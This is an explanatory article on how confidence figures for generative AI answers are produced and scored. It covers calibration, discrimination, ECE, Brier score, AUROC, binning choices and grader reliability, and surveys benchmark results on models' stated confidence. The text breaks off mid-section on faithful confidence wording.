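# Confidence Ranges for Generative AI Outputs: What Can Be Guaranteed and Which Methods and Protocols Are Missing

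## What a confidence figure for a generated answer means and how it is scored

A confidence figure is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that an answer is correct. Weather forecasts have long included such figures, and one standard way of checking them dates to a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*. Generative models have no dependable equivalent, and a chatbot's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have therefore developed ways to produce confidence figures, such as asking the model for a percentage or comparing several of its answers to the same question, and ways to score those figures against whether the answers were correct. These scores measure different qualities, so a figure can do perfectly on one of them and still be useless in practice.

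### How a model produces an answer

Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, defines a generative model as a learned probability distribution from which one can draw samples. For an input x, such as a typed question, the model specifies a distribution over possible outputs, and the user sees one draw from it. The outputs are texts for a language model and pictures for a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator.

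Text comes out piece by piece. A language model works on tokens, which are short groups of letters, and for any text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, sums up the process as assigning probabilities to sequences of words and sampling possible next words. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

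p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because each step is a random draw, the same question can get different answers. Operators control how much the answers vary with a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Another setting, top-k, discards all but the k most likely tokens. According to *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), sharply peaked distributions give repetitive text and flat ones give incoherent text.

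Commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. Engineers can remove this variation with specially written software, but this does not change the system's accuracy. Dobriban notes that a deterministic model still has no built-in guarantee of correctness, so it may repeat the same error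 every time.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

Some services return the text along with p(y | x), the probability that the model produces exactly that string of tokens. This is different from the probability that the claim in the text is true, so it is not a confidence figure for the claim.

The same claim can be worded in many ways, such as "15 pages" and "fifteen pages" in Dobriban's example, so the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence in the claim. Suppose someone asks how long a document is, and the model gives probability 0.45 to the first wording, 0.35 to the second and 0.20 to "12 pages". No wording gets more than 0.45, although the model would answer fifteen 80% of the time. Length also lowers the probability of an answer, whether or not its content is sound. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has probability 0.95, the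 whole answer has a probability of about 0.6%. Some researchers correct for this by taking the n-th root of the probability for an answer of n tokens, which here gives 0.95. The corrected number is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

Pooling equivalent wordings and correcting for length would still leave the main difficulty, which is that a probable answer can be wrong. The 80% in the example is the probability that the model will say fifteen pages. If the document has twelve, that answer is wrong whatever its probability. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text can give the mistaken answer a probability close to 1. Dobriban thinks nobody should expect these numbers to match any "true" probability, because the spaces of possible inputs and outputs are so large, and that weaker properties such as calibration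 are a more realistic hope. The same holds for images, where the probability of one exact arrangement of pixels would be minuscule whether or not the picture is faithful.

### What a "confidence range" could refer to

The phrase "confidence range" has no settled technical meaning for generated answers. It could mean a confidence figure as described so far, which is the probability that one particular answer is right.

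A confidence figure could also stand for an interval around a system's measured error rate. Suppose a system gets four of ten test questions wrong. Its measured error rate is 40%, but with so few questions, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 17% to 69%. More testing might narrow the interval to 38–42%, but it would still describe the system's average over many questions, so a user wouldn't know which individual answers are wrong.

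Finally, the phrase could mean the range of tasks and inputs for which a measured error rate holds. Every error rate depends on the population of questions, which Dobriban makes explicit by writing performance as an average over a distribution D of prompts. Nobody fully knows D when it represents the behaviour of future users. A rate measured on English exam questions may not hold for a clinic's handwritten notes. A range in this sense has no error rate attached until someone measures one within it. A secure operating range adds monitoring, resistance to manipulation, and abstention (declining to answer or passing the case to a person) when a case falls outside the range.

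A supplier who says a system is "95% confident" might mean any of these, and each would take different evidence to check. The scores below apply to confidence figures for single answers.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for each

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a model should be correct 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because whether a single answer is right or wrong cannot show that 80% was the proper figure for it.

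Discrimination is how well confidence figures separate correct answers from wrong ones. A system that gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

A small example is enough to work through all the scores. A system answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those five are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are correct. The simplest check compares averages:

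overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

The system is overconfident by 15 points. Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 9 points. The sign of the difference between mean confidence and accuracy shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident overall, but positive and negative errors cancel. A system that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones can therefore score zero.

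The expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents cancellation between groups. The analyst sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin b, drops the sign and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

In the example, the 0.9 group has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The 0.6 group has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The ECE equals the overconfidence here only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups.

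The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence figure sᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − cᵢ)²

The four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225, where lower is better.

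Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking and 1.0 to perfect separation, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The example has six correct and four wrong answers, hence 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the correct answer has the higher figure, in 2 it has the lower, and 10 are ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives

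AUROC = (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 17/24 ≈ 0.71

The treatment of ties can change the score. The formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts only strict inequalities, and on these ten answers it would return 12/24 = 0.50, the value for random guessing. The two versions agree when scores are finely graded, but language models that state their confidence in figures tend to repeat a few round numbers, which produces many ties. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the figures from each of six models.

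The risk-coverage curve shows discrimination in terms an operator can use. It plots the error rate among the answers kept against the share kept, with the least confident answers dropped first. If the example system answers only where its confidence is 0.9, it answers half the questions, with an error rate of 20%. If it answers everything, the error rate is 40%. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark of automatic marking, uses the equivalent accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the kept answers against the fraction rejected. Coverage here means the share of questions the system answers, whereas in conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with guaranteed average error rates, it means the share of cases in which the output meets the stated standard of correctness.

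### Why perfect calibration can be useless

A second system gives the same ten answers and attaches 0.6 to each. Six of the ten are correct, so its calibration is perfect and its ECE is 0. But the figures don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. All 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and keeping half of the answers leaves an expected error rate of 40%, the same as for all ten. The Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, slightly worse than that of the overconfident system.

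A third system starts from the original figures and corrects them, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. Analysts call this recalibration.

| Confidence figures on the same ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Expected error rate when answering half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 20% |

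Recalibration improved the ECE and the Brier score but did not change the AUROC, which stays the same under any correction that preserves the order of the answers. Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor discrimination, which requires a better source of confidence figures. Repairing calibration still takes enough graded answers of the right kind, and Dobriban warns that it may take a lot of them. The ECE of zero in the last row is too optimistic, because the table scores the correction on the same answers used to make it. On ten new answers, the ECE would almost certainly be above zero.

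The Brier score depends on both qualities, and the table can be used to separate their effects. A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Separating a group that is 80% correct from one that is 40% correct lowers the score by 0.04. Assigning the wrong confidence figures to those groups raises it by 0.025, to 0.225. The Brier score is therefore a sensible single summary, but it doesn't show which quality is responsible for a good or bad result. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, which is looser than the definition above. Its most accurate model answered 82.7% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer who answered 70.5% correctly had almost the same score, 0.105.

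On real data too, one method can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods for estimating the confidence of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. On one benchmark, BSDetector had an ECE of 15.7%, against 29.3% for SelfCheckGPT, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have picked BSDetector. But its AUROC was 45.0%, slightly worse than random ranking, against 79.6% for SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT also had the better Brier score, at 0.251 against 0.271.

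The problem gets worse as models improve. A system that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 to every answer has an ECE of 0, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE wherever accuracy is high. Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. An office that sends the least certain fifth of its cases to a human reviewer needs a good ranking, even if the numbers themselves are wrong. Calibration matters more when an office weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a delay, because it uses the numbers to calculate expected harm.

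### How the bins change the ECE

When confidence figures take more than a few values, an analyst has to choose how to bin them, and the choice affects the ECE. Suppose that three of the five answers at 0.9 had been correct, and four of the five at 0.6. In separate bins the gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.25. In one wide bin the mean confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.05. Merging bins never increases the ECE and can lower it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

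Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If the confidences in the original example differed in the third decimal place and each answer had its own bin, the accuracy in every bin would be 0 or 1, and the ECE would rise from 0.15 to about 0.39 with no change in the system's behaviour.

The choice of bins can change the ECE enough to affect comparisons between published results. Dai and Wang scored one set of answers and confidence figures from GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, the ECE was 0.082, 0.095 and 0.102. With ten equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, it was 0.051. Much of this variation arises because the confidence figures cluster on round numbers, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers into a different bin. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, the ECE was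 0.115 with ten equal-width bins and 0.078 with ten equal-count bins. GPT-5.2 has the lower ECE under either rule, but a reader who compared its equal-width value (0.082) from one paper with Maverick's equal-count value (0.078) from another would wrongly conclude that Maverick is better calibrated.

Comparisons of ECE values are more reliable when every value is computed with the same binning rule. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputes the average ECE of one model's published confidence figures under five binning rules and gets values from 0.133 to 0.156, but the original figures and two recalibrated versions rank in the same order under all five. Some methods set the bins automatically. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses one called ECESweep, which raises the number of bins for as long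 as accuracy still increases from each bin to the next. An ECE reported without its binning rule is hard to interpret, and the Brier score has the practical advantage of not needing one.

### Why the Brier score favours honest figures

Suppose that answers of a certain kind are correct with probability q and that the system reports p. The expected Brier score per answer is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

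The last term does not depend on the reported probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability q gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. With q = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9.

Some plausible alternatives are not proper. If the score were the absolute distance between figure and outcome instead of the squared distance, then for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, reporting 0.6 would give an average penalty of 0.48 and reporting 1.0 would give 0.40. A system tuned to that score would report 1.0 whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong. ECE is not proper either, because a system that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect result by attaching 0.6 to every answer, ignoring what it could know about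 individual answers. These incentives matter only when developers train models on the score or select models by it. Testing alone does not push a model's figures up or down.

Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as the baseline a useful system should beat. When a model declines to answer or its reply is unreadable, they record a random option at 25% confidence, because leaving these cases out would make models that refuse most often on difficult questions look better than they are. Other testers leave refusals out, so the same model can get different scores from different testers.

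### One answer or many attempts

A model's answer to the same question can vary from one draw to the next, so a confidence figure can refer either to a single answer or to the model's accuracy over repeated attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration compares the confidence figure with the correctness of the one answer the model gave. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, written μ, which is the share of its answers that would be correct over many attempts.

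Consider a question that a model gets right in 70% of attempts, so μ = 0.7. A perfect judge of the particular answer on the screen would say 1 or 0, depending on whether that answer is correct. A perfect judge of the model's ability would say 0.7 whatever the answer happened to be. Yang and colleagues define a Brier score for each target, (s − c)² for the response and (s − μ)² for the capability, averaged over questions, and prove how they relate:

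capability Brier = expected response Brier − average variance of correctness

For a single question, the variance is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.21 when μ = 0.7. A confidence of 0.9 then has an expected response score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Subtracting the variance leaves the capability score, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. A system that reports 0.7 has a capability score of 0 and an expected response score of 0.21, all of which comes from the randomness of the draw.

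Nobody can observe the expected accuracy μ directly, so Yang and colleagues estimate it by drawing 100 answers per question and grading each one. The standard error of such an estimate is at most 5 percentage points. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they could infer little about the ability of the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from a single wrong answer, because the questions it had just got wrong had expected accuracies spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. The difference between the correctness of one answer and the expected accuracy matters when a system can try several times. They predicted whether the model Qwen3-8B would solve mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. Using the correctness of one response as the confidence figure gave a mean squared error of 0.154. Using the expected accuracy gave 0.0005, but a low error was nearly guaranteed because the expected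 accuracy almost determines the chance of success in repeated attempts. The error of 0.013 from a probe, a small predictor that uses the model's internal activations before it answers, is more informative.

Someone about to act on one answer needs the probability that this particular answer is correct. Expected accuracy suits decisions made before any answer exists, such as which model should get a question or how many attempts to pay for. Anyone who reports a confidence figure should say which of the two it estimates, because a figure that is excellent for one purpose has avoidable error when used for the other.

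### Who decides that an answer is correct

Every score above requires an outcome already marked as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). For a multiple-choice question, a program determines the outcome by comparing a letter with the answer key. Free text needs a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, for example, counts an answer as correct when a model trained to detect logical implication finds, with a score above a set threshold, that the answer and the reference imply each other. A different threshold would produce different outcomes, and so a different ECE, Brier score and AUROC for the same confidence figures.

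*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of grader: programs that count overlapping words and language models acting as judges. The two kinds disagreed substantially about which answers were correct and, as a result, about which methods of estimating uncertainty worked best. Of 14 methods, 13 looked better when each was scored with the grader most favourable to it. With that choice, a method based on the least probable token in the answer went from ranking in the top three on 12.5% of the datasets to 50%, and answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, went from 31% to 56%.

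Random and systematic grading errors do different kinds of damage. If a grader reverses its verdict at random with probability p, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the AUROC shrinks towards 0.5:

noisy AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If the grader made random errors on 10% of answers, the 0.71 in the ten-answer example would fall to about 0.67. The relation is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. In a large enough test, random errors lower every method's score by the same rule and don't change the ranking. A grader that is consistently wrong about one kind of answer, such as long or unusually phrased ones, can raise some methods' scores and lower others', and this bias can't be detected from the scores alone.

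Part of the problem disappears when a program can verify the result. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, can grade generated code without a reference answer, and similar programs can check whether text obeys stated constraints. On a set of constrained-writing tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most approximate graders ranked methods differently from exact checking, because a valid text may have nothing in common with the reference text. Only the largest judge models, with instructions rewritten for the task, came close to the exact ranking.

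Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer that can be checked exactly, so the grader's reliability also needs to be tested. The recalibration study described above used labels made by a language model. When the study rescored only the 1,028 of 1,065 items on which an independent model agreed with the label, the ECE moved only from 0.143 to 0.138. This suggests that disagreements between the two models had little effect on the result, but the check can't detect mistakes they share. Using several judges also helps. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, a method's measured performance could have a standard deviation of 0.04, or roughly 8 points either way at 95% confidence. That is about as large as many of the differences between methods that such tests are meant to detect. Four judges with different models and instructions cut the spread roughly in half, and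 using more than about ten brought little further gain.

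## Asking a model to state its own confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its answer. Researchers call this verbalized or stated confidence. The model generates the figure token by token, like the rest of its text, so nothing in that process ensures that answers marked "85%" are right 85% of the time. In tests, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy has ranged from one percentage point to more than fifty, and its size often depends more on the task than on the model.

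### How researchers ask

In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a few sentences to each multiple-choice question, asking the model for the letter of its answer and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. They define 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Michael and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 and, for multiple-choice questions, ask for a probability for every option. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, they divide each one by the total.

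Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before or after it works on a problem. Asking before takes less computation, but asking after lets the model take its own reasoning into account. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two approaches. Confidence generally fell, as it should, after the model worked through a problem it got wrong. But asking after barely improved calibration on general-knowledge questions, and on logic problems it made the calibration of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, substantially worse.

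Researchers have asked models to state their own confidence since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed that suitably prompted models can give calibrated confidence figures. In 2023, Tian's and Xiong's groups got useful figures from models they could access only through a text interface. Xiong's group found that the figures were often too high, though less so in more capable models.

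Asking a model to state its confidence is common because it takes only one plain-text reply, so it works with any commercial model. Other methods need token probabilities or internal activations, which sellers often withhold, or several answers to the same question, which multiply the cost. Michael and colleagues could get no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek's models, and GPT-4o returned them only for the five most likely tokens. For three models that supplied token probabilities, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the token probabilities did.

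### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues' study appeared in May 2026. They preregistered it, which means they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. The averages below come from the results they list for each model.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
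|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | Estimating age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 84% | 59% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Weighted by number of questions, these rows average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Michael and colleagues report higher overall figures, 88% for confidence and 79% for accuracy, but the gap is the same 9 points.

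Individual models differed greatly from these averages, most of all on the 86 logic puzzles. Four models solved about 96% of the puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, yet their mean confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right 34% of the time with a mean confidence of 89%. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 82% mean confidence. Stated confidence was only weakly related to how many puzzles a model solved.

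On HaluEval, the researchers supply an answer instead of having the model write one. They tell the model that the answer is its own and ask how likely it is to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence in these answers was 96%, although nearly half were false, while o3's was 54%.

Most of the questions have fixed options, and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a readable answer, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", so the study leaves out some of the clearest cases of models expressing doubt.

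### A test in which the true probability is known

An ordinary test can't show whether 80% was a fair figure for a single answer. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed for the study, can. The model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables then supply the true probability. For a guess k and a radius r, it is

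p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over all ages i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the probability of surviving from the person's current age to age i. Changing the radius changes only the difficulty of the question.

With the 1-year radius, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year radius, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

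The models erred much more in their stated confidence than in their guesses. The best possible guesses would have had an average success probability of 56.8%, and the reasoning models reached 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%. The reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, while the chat models stated 66.5%. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

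Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, so each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older Anthropic chat model.

Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another model as a judge, and it found strong signs of memorisation in 22% of all answers and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they kept only the answers without such signs, models were still overconfident on hard questions, and reasoning models were still better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.044 against 0.133 for the others. But three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 answers left, so the comparison depends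 mainly on two Claude models. One of these (0.071) was only slightly better than GPT-4o (0.084), a chat model.

### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and therefore regresses towards the mean, which would produce the effect without vanity or any other motive.

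Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy, and a model gets 40% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right. If the model can't tell them apart and states 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole. An analyst who sorts the questions by difficulty will still find it 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. If the model can partly tell them apart, its stated confidence will move in the right direction but not far enough, so the analyst will find the same errors, only smaller.

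A hard-easy effect is therefore not proof of bad calibration. In LifeEval, though, it is stronger evidence, because the question states the radius and the models could have used it to adjust their confidence. Between the narrowest and the widest radius, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

The effect also makes any overall figure for overconfidence hard to apply to other uses. The 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions, and the same models would have appeared less overconfident on a test with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles. Michael and colleagues think difficulty explains only part of the gap, since a model can also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

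### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026 with somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They keep the 200 questions private so that developers can't train on them. Fifty questions concern objects moving in space and fifty are multi-step calculations. Another fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last fifty are meant to be unknowable, for example the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

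Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but that baseline has an advantage because a random guesser's failures are easy to predict. The perfectly calibrated system in the ten-answer example, which always stated 0.6, scored 0.24. It is fairer to compare each model's score with the one it would get by always stating its own overall accuracy. Of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat that score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly matched it. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly worse, at 0.367 against 0.247. Nearly all the confidence figures it stated were either close to 25 or above 80.

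Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores differ only after the third decimal place, far less than the variation between runs, but Opus also had the lower ECE, 0.069 against 0.086. Another pair shows more clearly that accuracy doesn't determine calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered about 69% of the questions correctly, but the Gemini model had an ECE of 0.198 and the Claude model 0.096.

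GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, which suggests that some of the questions were guessable.

The benchmark is small, and one person wrote all the questions, which are in English and multiple-choice. The human result comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Because the instructions give 25 as the figure for a guess, some of the models' low stated confidence may come from following the prompt.

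### Results for models released since mid-2026

Newer models can still be overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures and gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving each one in one or two sessions. Over the next three weeks, instances of the same model family worked on them with search tools and computation. An audit removed 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, but the model solved only 9, or 10.3%. A program checked the proofs, though some assume geometric facts without proof.

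The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a flat 10% for every problem would have earned. The stated chances were still somewhat useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and five of the other 70, though with only nine successes this difference is uncertain. The model's choice of problems probably also widened the gap between its stated chances and its results, because a list restricted to problems with high estimates will contain many whose estimates were too high. The gap might be smaller on problems chosen by someone else.

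On some other tasks, the confidence that OpenAI's recent models state is much closer to their actual accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on matching anonymous answers to the ages of their writers. GPT-4o, from 2024, overstated its accuracy by 60 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol overstated its accuracy by one. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that some models were well calibrated on a much harder task, naming the author of an anonymous text, even though their accuracy was low.

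| Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Resolving open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering by agents | 98% | 82% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching answers to writers' ages | 64% | 63% | *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* |
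| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 14% | 11% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | 15% | 17% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text* |

When Claude Opus 5.5 named an author with a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 76% of the time, against 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's models were also less overconfident than OpenAI's in two other tests. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the agents' question-answering task. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents predicted their own scores on hidden tests, which is an estimate of quality and not a probability of being right. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. The previous generation showed no such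 difference, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated themselves by about 20 points. However, the older models gave their estimates in the same turn as the work and the newer ones in a separate turn, so the change may not be due to the models alone.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a comparison of models that check texts for false statements, found that overconfidence depended more on the task than on the model. Across its main models, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

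One long-running series of calibration figures comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI asks each model for an answer and a confidence figure, then computes the root-mean-square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. In August 2025 the errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's February 2026 table, which lists errors of 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49 for GPT-5 Pro.

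The lower errors need not mean better self-assessment. A model that always stated 95% confidence would have an error of 90 points at 5% accuracy and 50 points at 45% accuracy. Gemini's accuracy was 46%, so its error is about what constant near-certainty would produce. The test's design also makes models look more overconfident, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. The answer key also contains mistakes, which can cause justified, confident answers to be marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

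### Whether cautious wording reflects uncertainty

Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence level and instead judge its confidence from its wording, such as "it is" or "it might be". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording matches the model's internal uncertainty, a match it calls faithful calibration. This is separate from accuracy, since a model that is internally certain of a falsehood and states it firmly is still faithfully calibrated.

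For each step of a model's written reasoning, another model rates how decisive the wording sounds, D, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimate the model's internal confidence in that step, C, also from 0 to 1, and compute

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

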